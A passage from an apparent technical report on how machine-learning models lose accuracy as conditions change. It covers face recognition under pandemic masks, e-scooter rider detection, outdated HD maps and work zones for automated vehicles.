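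Lin and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell from one group to the next. Networks trained only on the labelled pictures lost 1.7 to 2.8 points. Classifiers built on a larger network that had first learned general visual features from 700,000 earlier, unlabelled pictures lost only 0.5 to 1.2 points. They were also more accurate overall, at about 92% compared with at best 78%. It's not clear how much of the improvement came from the extra pictures and how much from the larger network, because Lin and colleagues changed both together.

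The dataset may understate the real loss because the way its pictures were selected favours typical ones. Lin and colleagues searched for pictures of each subject with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and kept the roughly one in a thousand that matched best. Crowd workers then removed the wrong ones. A camera that looked too strange for CLIP to recognise would probably have been left out. However, Lin and colleagues also chose subjects that were known to have changed, which raises the measured loss.

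CLEAR is still in use. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning, uses a version with 100 classes and about 109,000 images for each of ten years. But the pictures end in 2014, so they provide little information about today's streets.

The networks in the 2022 experiments are also small by today's standards. The score of a current model trained on far more images may well drop less on later data, as the pre-training result suggests, but such a model is also harder to test with a date split. If its pre-training images came from the whole internet, they probably include the "later" years, so the test no longer measures how the model performs on data from after its training. A small drop could mean either that the model is robust or that it had already trained on images from those years.

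Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, come closest to claiming a general law. They paired 32 datasets with four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a small neural network, and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. They simulated 20,000 deployments at random dates. Each time, they trained the model on the preceding year of data, waited a random number of days *dT*, and divided its squared error by the error it had at the start:

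E_rel(dT) = MSE(t_0 + dT) / MSE(t_0)

A ratio of 1 means the model's mean squared error is the same as when the model was new, and a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

Models decayed at different rates, which the 91% figure doesn't show. Some stayed accurate for years, some got worse slowly, and others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low while the occasional large errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year, while a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. A model's age alone is therefore a poor guide to when it needs retraining. None of the 32 datasets contains images. They all consist of numbers, such as next-day weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, hospital waiting times and the prices of 11 stocks.

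Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They are partly right, because the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unaffected. But if nobody retrains a model, its expected error can grow only if the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes. That can happen even when a graph of the outcome looks steady, so excluding datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, as Vela and colleagues did, does not rule out a shift in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The practical lesson for a manufacturer is the one they draw, that watching the data for drift is not enough to tell whether a model still works.

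### Tests in which little or nothing was lost

Some date splits show hardly any loss. In an appendix on shifts that did little harm, Koh and colleagues trained a language model on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and had it predict the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2018. It got 76.0% right, slightly more than the 75.0% it scored on its training reviews, so the later reviews were, if anything, a little easier. A comparison model trained on the later years revealed a small loss that this score alone would have hidden. It did better in every year, but by 1.1 points at most, so C − B in the notation above was tiny.

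A model can lose about one point over five years, while the satellite model lost four in two years. The way people praise a product changes slowly, and so does the meaning of five stars. A developer has to ask how fast the features that a particular model relies on are changing, which can't be judged from elapsed time alone.

Koh and colleagues give more detail on BDD100K, the collection of American dashcam images in which a change of location reduced accuracy only slightly. The network had to identify which of nine categories, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in each image. After training on images from New York, it scored 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on images from California. In a separate experiment on time of day, accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of day and non-daytime images and 89.7% on non-daytime images alone.

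These results are weak evidence that driving systems keep working when conditions change, partly because neither experiment compares one year with another. In the time-of-day experiment, about half the training images were also taken outside daylight hours, so the test conditions were not new. Koh and colleagues also suspect that the task was too easy, and they conclude that more demanding tasks, such as detection, would make better tests for driving. A pair of tail lights is enough to show that a picture contains a car, but drawing an accurate box around that car in the dark is much harder, and other researchers found that detection did get worse at night.

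Average accuracy doesn't measure crash risk, for the same reason that average error doesn't. The drops in the date-split studies can show that a model has gone out of date, but not that it has become dangerous, and a stable average doesn't prove that a model is safe.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) tests models that predict where other vehicles will go in the next five seconds. Its driving data consist of 600,000 ten-second scenes from the Russian company Yandex's self-driving fleet. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. On scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow, the average distance between the best predicted path and the real one was 24% to 31% larger than in dry Moscow, depending on the model.

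That is a substantial loss, but Malinin and colleagues split the scenes by place and weather, not by year. The result therefore concerns a vehicle that has moved, which is one of the look-alikes of coverage decay. The driving data do not test the passing of years at all. (Their separate weather-forecasting data do put later dates in the test set, but only within a single year and together with a change of climate zone.)

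A proper date split for driving would need recordings of the same roads over several years, made with the same cameras, because a drop in scores might otherwise come from a new lens rather than new traffic. Annotators would have to apply the same labelling rules throughout, because a change in what counts as a "rider" would look like a change in the street. The test would also need enough examples of whatever is new to score them separately.

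### Face masks as a sudden change

When the world changes gradually, researchers have to separate the effects of many changes. The spread of face masks in early 2020 was close to a controlled experiment. Within weeks, millions of people began covering half their faces in public, and every face recognition algorithm then in use had been developed when few people did.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, was already testing such algorithms. It concentrated on verification, in which software compares a new photograph with a stored one and decides whether they show the same person. At a border, for example, the software compares a new picture of a traveller with the photograph from their visa application. The algorithm calculates a similarity score and accepts the match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can mistakenly reject the right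 person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong one (a false match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a fair test has to report both.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic on 6.2 million photographs of about a million people. They used software to draw masks on the border photographs, varying the shape, colour and nose coverage, and left the application photographs unaltered. They had each border photograph with and without a mask, so the person, camera and lighting were the same and only the mask could explain the difference in results. In the terms of the mixture model, they measured R_0 and R_Q on the same faces.

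The drawback of this control is that the masks were not real. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) explain in *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* that a program located 68 points on each face and used them to draw a solid shape over it. The drawn masks therefore fit every face, whereas real ones come in a few sizes and slip. The drawn masks also had no patterns, folds or logos, and could not affect the camera. With a real black mask, a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically may brighten the picture and wash out the area around the eyes, which is the part the algorithm can still use. Some cameras may fail to find or focus on a masked face.

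Real masks might produce more errors or fewer. Washed-out eyes would make recognition harder, but a mask that slips below the nose would make it easier. Ngan and colleagues advise operators of face recognition systems to measure accuracy on their own images of people in real masks.

### What happened to the pre-pandemic algorithms

Every one of the 89 algorithms rejected more people when they wore masks. Without masks, the most accurate ones failed to recognise about 0.3% of people at a threshold that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000. With the largest masks, which covered about 70% of the face, this rose to about 5%. Many others did far worse, including some that had failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked faces but failed on between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

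Models with similar scores on old data can perform very differently on new data, as two algorithms in the conference slides show. With a wide, light-blue mask in the usual position, one algorithm's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, and the other's from 1% to 43%. Before the pandemic, a buyer would have seen a difference of only 0.6 percentage points between them. Different random starting points had the same effect on a smaller scale in the yearbook experiment.

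Mask shape and color also affected the results. Wide masks caused about twice as many false rejections as rounder ones, and most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, for reasons that Ngan and colleagues could not explain. A test set therefore needs more specific categories than "people wearing masks". A developer who added only light-blue masks to it would have underestimated the problem for most algorithms.

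In most cases in this experiment, a mask slightly reduced the rate of false matches, in which an impostor is accepted, usually by less than half. Most errors were rejections of people the system should have accepted. At a border, that means a delay and probably a conversation with an officer. The usual remedy is to try again while facing the camera properly, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm fails systematically. A similar problem affects a vehicle's camera, which records many frames of the same cyclist. One good frame can make up for several bad ones if the errors are random, but the extra frames add little if the network consistently makes errors on that kind of cyclist.

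The error rates themselves do not carry over to vehicles. Face verification is close to a worst case for masks, because the algorithm has to tell people apart by features that the mask hides. A pedestrian detector only has to find a person, and the face is a small part of a body seen from 30 metres away, so masks probably matter much less. Driver monitoring, in which a camera inside a partly automated car checks whether the driver is paying attention, probably lies in between, because a mask hides a yawn but leaves the eyes and the angle of the head visible. To measure either effect, an engineer would have to test that system on people in masks.

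### How much developers recovered, and how quickly

Four months after its first mask report, NIST published a second, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), which added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020. It used the same photographs and method, so the results of the two reports are comparable. The table shows the factor by which a mask raised the median algorithm's false non-match rate.

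| Top edge of the mask | Submitted before mid-March 2020 | Submitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 | 6 |
| Usual position over the nose | 25 | 20 |
| Near the eyes | 36 | 30 |

About eight months into the pandemic, the median error rate on masked faces had fallen by about 25%. Some otherwise competitive algorithms still rejected between 10% and 40% of masked people. NIST didn't know which developers had designed their new algorithms to handle masks, so the median may include many algorithms that weren't designed for them. The median therefore reflects what a buyer would have found on the market rather than what a determined developer could achieve.

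The improvement is clearer in the results of individual developers, some of whom cut their false rejections by as much as a factor of ten. In one case from the slides, the failure rate on masked faces fell from 43% before March 2020 to 5% in July. So a developer who knew what had changed could recover most of a very large loss in accuracy within months.

The best algorithms improved much less. In the second report they still failed on about 5% of faces with the largest masks, the same as in the first. In the best cases, masks raised the failure rate from 0.3–0.5% to 2.4–5%, and one pre-pandemic algorithm had already achieved 2.4% with a mask in the usual position. Most of the recovery came from weaker algorithms catching up with those that had happened to handle masks well from the start. Part of the remaining gap may be permanent, since a mask hides the chin however much training data is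 used. Ngan and colleagues compare the accuracy on masked faces at the end of 2020 to the best accuracy on unmasked faces in mid-2017, so masks had set the field back about three years.

New data might restore more of the lost accuracy for e-scooter riders than for masked faces, because an e-scooter doesn't hide its rider the way a mask hides part of a face. But face recognition probably recovered faster than driving systems would. Everyone knew what had changed and when, so developers didn't have to discover the problem first. They could draw masks on the photographs they already had and keep the correct labels, because a mask doesn't change who somebody is. They could also submit a new algorithm to NIST without first proving that a vehicle would still brake correctly.

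In the first report, only one photograph of each pair had a mask. In the second, Ngan and colleagues put masks on both, as might happen when an airport passenger is photographed in a mask at check-in and again at the gate. Many algorithms then rejected fewer genuine passengers, but most of them also accepted more impostors, with false match rates 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold. A plausible reason is that masks make a large area of both faces look similar.

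This would have looked like an improvement in a test that measured only false rejections. Only two of the algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant regardless of which photographs showed masked faces. A change in the world can also replace one kind of error with another in a vehicle. For example, a network that has learned to detect e-scooter riders might make the vehicle brake for parked e-scooters.

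In response, NIST has run every verification algorithm submitted since the start of the pandemic on both masked and unmasked photographs, because real checks involve both. The number of algorithms in the mask test grew from 152 in the second report to 198 by mid-2021, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's page from after July 2023, gives the number as 263. These counts show that developers were still submitting algorithms three years after masks arrived, but they don't measure how much more of the lost accuracy the newer algorithms recovered.

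## Detection studies of e-scooters and new vehicle designs

Rental e-scooters began to spread through American cities around 2017. In *E Scooter Related Injuries Are on the Rise*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that emergency visits for e-scooter injuries nearly doubled each year, from 7,700 in 2017 to 14,500 in 2018 and 27,700 in 2019. Zheng, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Roadway Obstacle Detection for Electric Scooters*, cite a separate estimate that injuries rose from 8,566 in 2017 to 56,847 in 2022.

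Rental trips followed a different course. Americans took 136 million trips on shared bikes and scooters in 2019, according to Prabu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Assessment and Mitigation of E-Scooter Crashes with Naturalistic Driving Data*, and 63% of those trips, or about 86 million, were on e-scooters. Five years later the figure for all of North America was 85 million, as InTransition's *Shared micromobility trips hit record high* reported. Privately owned scooters probably explain much of the gap between flat rentals and rising injuries. When CPSC staff followed up on people hurt in 2024, rentals accounted for only 35% of the injuries, as Tark (2026), in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*, reports. So a manufacturer that tracked exposure through rental statistics, which are easy to get, could have missed most of the riders. (Rentals are growing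 again too. NACTO, an association of city transport departments, counted 58 million shared e-scooter trips in its member cities in 2025, up 29% in a year.)

Injury counts are only a rough guide to how often cars encounter e-scooters, because most injured riders fell off without being hit. *Safer Micromobility*, a report by the International Transport Forum, attributes 8–19% of e-scooter casualties but more than 86% of deaths to collisions with motor vehicles. Deaths known to CPSC rose from 1 in 2017 to 46 in 2023. If exposure doubled every year, the risk budget in the earlier worked example would last 5.6 years instead of 2.8.

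Exposure can also jump when a fleet moves to a new area. Before Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its engineers compared those streets with suburban Chandler, where it already operated. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that people on scooters and skateboards were 8 to 9 times as common in the denser areas. Riders within 3 metres and moving faster than 5 m/s were 17 times as common. If exposure in a single city doubled every year, it would take about three years to grow eightfold.

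### What the driving datasets call an e-scooter rider

Researchers train and compare detectors on a handful of public datasets, most of them about as old as the rental e-scooter or older.

| Dataset | Recorded no later than | Classes for people in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2011 | Pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist |
| Cityscapes | 2016 | Person, rider |
| BDD100K | 2018 | Person, rider |
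| nuScenes | 2018 | Several kinds of pedestrian, including "personal mobility" |
| Waymo Open | 2020 | Pedestrian, cyclist |

None of the five datasets has a separate class for e-scooters. That was reasonable for KITTI and Cityscapes, since there were hardly any to label. But a class can include e-scooters by definition even if its images don't show any. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset whose classes are much like those of Cityscapes, defines a rider as anyone who uses a device to travel. An e-scooter rider fits that definition, but a network that learned "rider" from cyclists and motorcyclists may not recognise one.

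Labelling rules can also hide the problem. Scale, a data-labelling company, has annotators mark people on scooters as "pedestrian with object", the same class as someone pushing a pram. If a developer merges all the pedestrian classes, a network that outputs "pedestrian" for an e-scooter rider is scored as correct, even on a newly recorded test set.

In nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, annotators labeled e-scooter riders separately. The "personal mobility" class has 395 boxes, or 0.03% of the total, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians, according to the nuScenes data card. But the benchmark built on the dataset doesn't use these labels. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that its developers merged similar classes and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so finding or missing a rider in this class doesn't affect a detector's score.

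Excluding rare classes is statistically sensible, since nobody can measure accuracy reliably on a few hundred boxes from a handful of streets. But it also removes new kinds of road user, which are always rare at first. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset designed to fill the e-scooter gap, likewise leaves out mopeds and large cargo bikes because they were too rare in Gothenburg and would have unbalanced the data. If delivery companies there switch to cargo bikes, new data will be needed to cover them.

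Newer class lists are more specific. *Mixed Signals* (2025) has a class for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, and *LynxScenes* (2026), a dataset for walking robots with wheels, separates scooters from scooter riders.

### What detectors do with e-scooter riders

In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) knew of no earlier vision model for detecting e-scooter riders. They started with YOLOv3, a widely used detector trained on 80 classes, including "person" but not "e-scooter". YOLOv3 drew boxes around e-scooter riders and labelled them "person".

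A second step separated riders from walkers. A program made each "person" box three times as wide and a quarter taller, extending it downwards to include any scooter. A smaller network, MobileNetV2, then classified the enlarged crop as a rider or a non-rider. It learned from about 18,900 crops, half of them showing riders. Most of the crops came from a car with six cameras that had recorded 83 encounters with e-scooters.

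They tested the whole system on 276 images from 12 encounters on a different day. The images contained 171 instances of riders. The system correctly identified 127 (74%), misclassified 13 as pedestrians and missed the other 31.

In the study by Apurv and colleagues, YOLOv3 found 140 of the 171 e-scooter riders (82%) but only 622 of the 985 other people (63%). This doesn't prove that riders are easier to find, since the researchers picked out encounters with riders, who may therefore have been closer to the car on average. But it does suggest that distance caused most of the misses, as Apurv and colleagues observe, rather than the unfamiliar vehicle. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (Hassanin, Alsheikh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, links missed e-scooters to the small share of two-wheelers in KITTI and nuScenes.

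The size of the loss therefore depends on what counts as an error. The original detector's error rate on riders was 18% when it only had to find a person, half its rate on everyone else. The rate was 100% when it also had to distinguish riders from walkers, because it had no class for riders. The added classifier mislabelled 13 of the 140 riders that YOLOv3 had found (9%). These percentages are less certain than a sample of 171 instances would suggest, because many of the instances show the same few people in different frames.

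Riders are harder to classify when something hides the scooter, which is often the only clear difference between a rider and a pedestrian. A parked car can hide the whole scooter and leave the rider's upper body visible. This happens more often in cities, where riders pass between vehicles, street furniture and other people. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) notes that a detector may miss or misclassify these partly hidden riders. Training a classifier on web images of such riders improved classification in that study, according to Rasch and Pai.

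By 2026 e-scooter riders were among the easier things to detect, at least for networks trained on them. Rasch and Pai recorded video in Gothenburg from July 2024 to June 2025 and labelled 8,706 images containing 5,091 e-scooter riders. They kept all frames from the same scene in the same data split, then fine-tuned three detectors already trained on other images. The table shows the average precision of the best one, RF-DETR. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or draws inaccurate boxes.

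| Class | Small in the image | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Cyclist | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Parked e-scooter | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Pedestrian | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Parked bicycle | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The detectors scored highest on e-scooter riders at every object size, so the result isn't just an effect of pedestrians being further away. About 4,000 labelled riders in the training set were enough to achieve this. But Rasch and Pai did not report how the detectors did before fine-tuning, so the scores don't show how poorly they handled e-scooter riders originally. Rasch and Pai filmed in one city, mostly in daylight and good weather, from a bicycle, from an e-scooter or on foot, but never from a car. The detectors scored low on small objects, which matters because a vehicle needs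 to detect distant road users early enough to react.

### From the wrong label to the brakes

An automated vehicle has to predict where other road users will be in a few seconds, and many systems base that prediction partly on the class label. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and moving bicycles 4 m/s. Prabu and colleagues analysed 203 encounters between a car and e-scooters, mainly in Indianapolis, and found that the e-scooters averaged 3.8 m/s and reached 9 m/s in the fastest case. A typical e-scooter is therefore about as fast as a bicycle and three times as fast as a pedestrian.

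Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from the point where its path crosses a rider's. The rider is 11 m from the same point. If the software assumes the rider is moving at walking pace, it predicts that the rider will get there after 8.5 seconds, well after the car has passed at 3 seconds, so it doesn't brake. In fact the rider gets there after 2.9 seconds, almost exactly when the car does.

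The car can still avoid a crash if it corrects the prediction in time. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 m to stop, so it must start braking within about 2.2 seconds. Tracking software measures speed from how far an object moves between frames, and a prediction based on that speed would probably be right long before then. But if the rider comes out from behind a parked truck when the car is 15 m from the crossing point, the car has less than 0.7 seconds to detect the rider, measure their speed and start braking. A prediction that starts from the right class saves some of that time.

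Prabu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the encounters as potential conflicts, meaning that the car and the e-scooter were on course to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. In ten of these, the two would have collided in under two seconds if neither had braked or turned. People were driving the cars, so these figures describe the situations an automated vehicle would face, not how well it would handle them.

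In many encounters, it does no harm if the detector draws a correct box around an e-scooter rider but assigns the wrong class. Nearly three quarters of the encounters in Indianapolis were parallel, with the e-scooter travelling in the same direction as the car or the opposite one. In a parallel encounter, an error in the predicted speed matters little as long as the rider keeps to the same line. The wrong class also matters little if the rider is moving at walking pace, or if the planner ignores the label and uses the measured speed. Missing the rider altogether is much more serious, because the software then has nothing to track.

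Putting e-scooter riders in the same class as cyclists would get their speed roughly right, but not always their path. Zhang and Leschik (2025) compared recorded trajectories and found that e-scooter riders rode the wrong way and illegally used pedestrian areas more often than cyclists did. Waymo found that its test scenarios from Chandler covered riders who travelled along the road like vehicles or over a crossing like pedestrians, but did not adequately cover riders who went the wrong way or who started on a crossing and suddenly left it. Kusano and colleagues describe adding scenarios for these cases, including one in which a parked pickup truck hides the scooter from the car until late.

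The detection studies measured how detectors labeled objects, and the trajectory studies measured speeds and paths, but none of them counted how often a wrong label made an automated vehicle brake too late. The two-second figure above comes from invented distances, and a real system's margin depends on its sensors and software.

### New vehicle designs

There is much less evidence about new kinds of vehicle. The closest evidence is about construction vehicles, which vary greatly in size and shape. In *nuScenes*, a detector that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had an average precision of 68% on cars but only 4% on construction vehicles. A camera-based detector scored 48% and 7%. *nuScenes* attributes the low scores to this variation and to the rarity of construction vehicles, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

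The scores also exaggerate the danger, because the benchmark scores each class separately. If a network draws a good box around an excavator but labels it a truck, the benchmark counts a missed construction vehicle, even though the car would still steer around it. Both detectors are now old, so the measured gap is out of date.

Ordinary differences in vehicle design seem to matter less. The same detectors lost between 1% and 8% of their overall score on images from Singapore, where many vehicles look different from those in Boston. The lidar detector lost the least. But the training data included Singapore, so this result is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle a shape that appears in no training image.

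For the designs that people most often worry about, the evidence is thinner still:

- **Cargo bikes** are missing from the *MicroVision* test, as are bicycles with trailers as a separate class. The long box at the front could plausibly confuse a detector, but that is a guess.
- **Delivery robots** now appear in some class lists. *LynxScenes* has a class for robot dogs, which makes a test possible, but a class list is not a test result.
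- **Driverless vehicles without a cab** can have two identical ends. Detectors estimate which way a vehicle faces partly from its appearance, so they might get the direction of travel wrong until it moves. This is a worry without a measurement behind it.
- **New light signatures**, such as a single light bar across the whole front or turquoise lamps that mark a car as driving itself, are also only a worry. They would matter most at night and to software that reads brake lights and indicators.

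A new car design is probably a milder change than the e-scooter was. The car still has wheels and drives in a lane at the speed of other cars, so a system can predict its movement reasonably well even with a poor label. A delivery robot that crosses from the pavement to the road at walking pace is more like the e-scooter, because no existing class describes both its appearance and its movement.

### Detecting objects without naming them

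The problem may be fading, because newer systems depend less on a fixed list of object classes. An occupancy network, for example, divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is occupied, without naming the object. The planner then avoids the occupied cells, so a cargo bike, an excavator or an overturned sofa is treated as an obstacle even if nobody has added it to a list. Lidar helps because it measures the distance to a surface directly, and an unfamiliar vehicle reflects light as well as a familiar one.

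Occupancy networks largely remove the risk that a car drives into an object because its software has no category for it, but some small objects are still hard to detect. Bicycles reflect fewer laser pulses than cars do, and the *nuScenes* lidar detector had an average precision of only 1% on them. Many of the misses were probably parked or hidden bicycles away from the road, and counting only those on mapped roads and pavements raised the score to 30%. An e-scooter without a rider is even thinner than a bicycle. Occupancy networks also learn from recorded data, so a change in the street can affect them, though presumably less than it affects a network that has to classify objects.

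Detecting which cells are full now is not enough to predict which will be full in three seconds. Some occupancy methods also estimate how the contents of each cell are moving, which would correct the walking-pace error in the example above. But they would still extend the rider's path in much the same direction, and so would miss the rider's sudden turn off the crossing in Waymo's test scenario. Predicting that turn requires some knowledge of how people ride scooters. Identifying objects also helps the car decide when not to brake, since a drifting plastic bag fills cells too.

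The other approach keeps the names but removes the fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector learns from huge numbers of captioned images, so an engineer can prompt it to find "a person riding an e-scooter" without labelling any boxes. Driving software is also starting to use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind such detectors. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path and can explain the decision in words. Some combine a fast mode for immediate reactions with a slower one that reasons step by step about rare or complex scenes. The slower mode could work out that an unfamiliar machine with someone standing on it will probably move like a scooter, but it might not do so within the 0.7 seconds available in the case of the hidden rider.

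The optimists are mostly right about e-scooters. Waymo was already testing specifically for scooter riders in 2022, and the Gothenburg results show that a pretrained detector needs only a few thousand examples to find them more reliably than it finds pedestrians. Those results come from fine-tuning, so they don't show how well a model handles a road user it has never trained on. Researchers can no longer use e-scooters to test that, because recent pretraining data already include them. A fair test would need a newer kind of road user, with separate scores for finding it, naming it and predicting its path.

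Pretraining data also have an end date, even if it is later than a driving dataset's. A system trained on images up to 2025 may be unable to name a vehicle that goes on sale in 2027, and an engineer can't search for the vehicle by name until somebody has noticed it. The system may still do better than YOLOv3 did with the e-scooter, for which the closest label it could give was "person". If the newer system recognises "a person standing on a small motorised platform", it has most of the information needed to predict the speed.

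## Field surveys of changed roads, signs and maps

Road crews repaint lanes, move crossings and put up signs, and legislators change traffic rules without any physical change to the road. Such changes can mislead an automated vehicle because its camera and lidar models may have been trained on roads that looked different, or because its stored map may no longer match the road.

Suppose a city turns a three-lane road into a two-lane one. The crew removes the old paint, leaving faint dark strips on the asphalt. A network trained on few images of such strips may classify one as a lane boundary, and the planner then steers along it. The dataset has gone out of date in the same way as with e-scooters.

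Many automated vehicles also carry a high-definition (HD) map, a record of lanes, crossings and other features that is accurate to within centimetres. Some planners keep the car almost strictly to the mapped lanes. If the map still shows three lanes after repainting has removed one, the car may plan a path along the missing lane, even though its camera has detected the new lines correctly. A map is also a dataset, in which the input is a position and the answer is the road layout there. Repainting changes the answer but not the position, so for the map it is a concept shift. Because the coordinates don't look unusual, the vehicle can discover the error only by comparing the map with its sensor data.

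### How often roads change

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, published the first public dataset of real map changes. They searched thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of automated vehicles, made over more than nine months. The dataset contains 1,043 recordings from six American cities, averaging 54 seconds each. In more than 200 of them, the road no longer matches the vehicle's onboard map. Three panels of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described the changes.

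The dataset samples the vehicles' routes every 5 m, which gives 54,200 positions, 3,800 of them near a change. At 83% of those 3,800 positions, only the lanes had changed. At the rest, a crossing had appeared or disappeared, sometimes along with a lane change. (Lane changes extend much further along a road than crossings do, so the percentage exaggerates how common they are.)

These counts don't give a rate of change, because Lambert and Hays looked for recordings with changes. To estimate the rate, they divided each city into 30 m by 30 m squares and selected those that the fleet had visited at least five times in five months.

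| City | Squares with a changed lane or crossing, per 1,000 in five months |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

At the pace seen over the five months, about 1.6% of Pittsburgh's squares would change in a year, compared with less than 0.2% of Palo Alto's. A map may need attention every month in one city but be safe to leave for a year in another. The figures cover only ordinary city streets, and the five months may include most of a city's paving season or very little of it.

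A vehicle entering a square at random had a 1 in 18,124 chance of meeting a changed lane or crossing, or about one change every 540 km if each square represents 30 m of driving. A vehicle using a five-month-old map of Pittsburgh would meet a changed square about every 4 km if it drove evenly across the city. The difference is most likely due to maintenance, because the fleet's map is wrong about a change only until somebody corrects it.

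The available rates of change for speed limits come from companies that sell map data and so have a reason to stress how quickly it ages. HERE puts the rate at 10% a year. In *Unified Speed Restrictions*, an article for HERE's competitor TomTom, Wilkinson (2026) writes that temporary restrictions make up more than 10% of all speed limits.

### Detecting an outdated map

Lambert and Hays also trained networks to compare a camera image with a drawing of what the map shows at that location. Real changes were too scarce to train on, so they kept those for testing and made training examples by falsifying correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a bike lane.

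The best network that used the forward camera view scored 84% on falsified maps but only 73% on real changes. The score averages the accuracy on changed and unchanged places, so guessing would get 50%. Networks that used a reconstructed overhead view scored higher on falsified maps, at about 91%, but lower on real changes, at about 67%. Testing only on falsified maps would therefore have overestimated both designs and favored the one that did worse on real changes.

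The best network recognised 72% of changed places and 74% of unchanged ones, which would still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Out of a million squares that a vehicle enters, about 55 contain a change. The network would catch 40 of those but also flag 260,000 unchanged squares, or about 6,500 false alarms for each change it caught. Lambert and Hays accept that their detectors are not accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

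Combining reports from many vehicles should help, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a method that divides the road network into short links and uses data from passing cars to estimate the probability that each link has changed. An update starts when that probability is high enough. The method was 90% accurate on links where the map was changing.

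More recent systems both detect changes and repair the map. With *RTMap* (2025), each vehicle locates itself on the stored map, builds a new one from its sensors and sends back the differences to update the shared map. *M3TR* (2024) starts from a partly outdated map and uses sensor data to complete it.

Recorded examples of real changes are still scarce. *M3TR* calls the Lambert and Hays dataset, by then three years old, the largest public one. *SceneEdited* (2025), a city-scale benchmark for updating three-dimensional maps, creates its outdated scenes by editing. This may inflate scores again because most artificial changes are not logically consistent with the sensor data, as *M3TR* points out. For instance, an editor might insert a crossing where the pavement has no dropped kerb.

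### Work zones

Lambert and Hays left out temporary changes because they thought a vehicle's object detectors should deal with cones and barriers. This is hard for a detector because work zones override the usual rules and lane markings, no two are alike, and the instructions can change while a car waits, as when a worker turns a "STOP" sign round to "SLOW".

Older driving datasets contain very few work zones. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, searched the dashcam dataset BDD100K and found work zones in 0.4% of its images. They therefore assembled their own dataset of 7,416 images from 18 American cities, covering more than 5,000 work zones. Annotators outlined 15 types of object, including cones and arrow boards, and transcribed 360 different sign texts. Nearly all the images were taken in daytime and good weather.

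Two open-vocabulary detectors had an average precision of 3% and 4% on these images. Mask R-CNN, an older type of network, reached 30% after training on them. Part of the gap may come from trade terms such as "tubular marker", which rarely appear in image captions, but the detectors also did badly on familiar objects such as fences. Both detectors are now several years old, so a current model might do much better.

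Detectors trained in one city also worked less well in others, because barriers and work vehicles look different from place to place. Ghosh and colleagues tried to adapt a detector to new cities without labelling any images there. Its precision on vertical panels, which mark the edge of a lane, was still 21 points lower than with labels from those cities.

A car can recognise every cone in a work zone and still choose the wrong path between them. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving itself on 211 simulated routes through work zones. It compared two general driving models, SimLingo and TransFuser++, with its own model, BF++, which was trained on simulated work zones. The driving score rewards progress along the route and deducts points for collisions and other faults.

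| Model | Driving score | Share of route completed | Routes driven successfully | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 87% | 34% | 47 |
| BF++, camera | 63.0 | 87% | 31% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74% | 37% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50% | 2% | about 244 |

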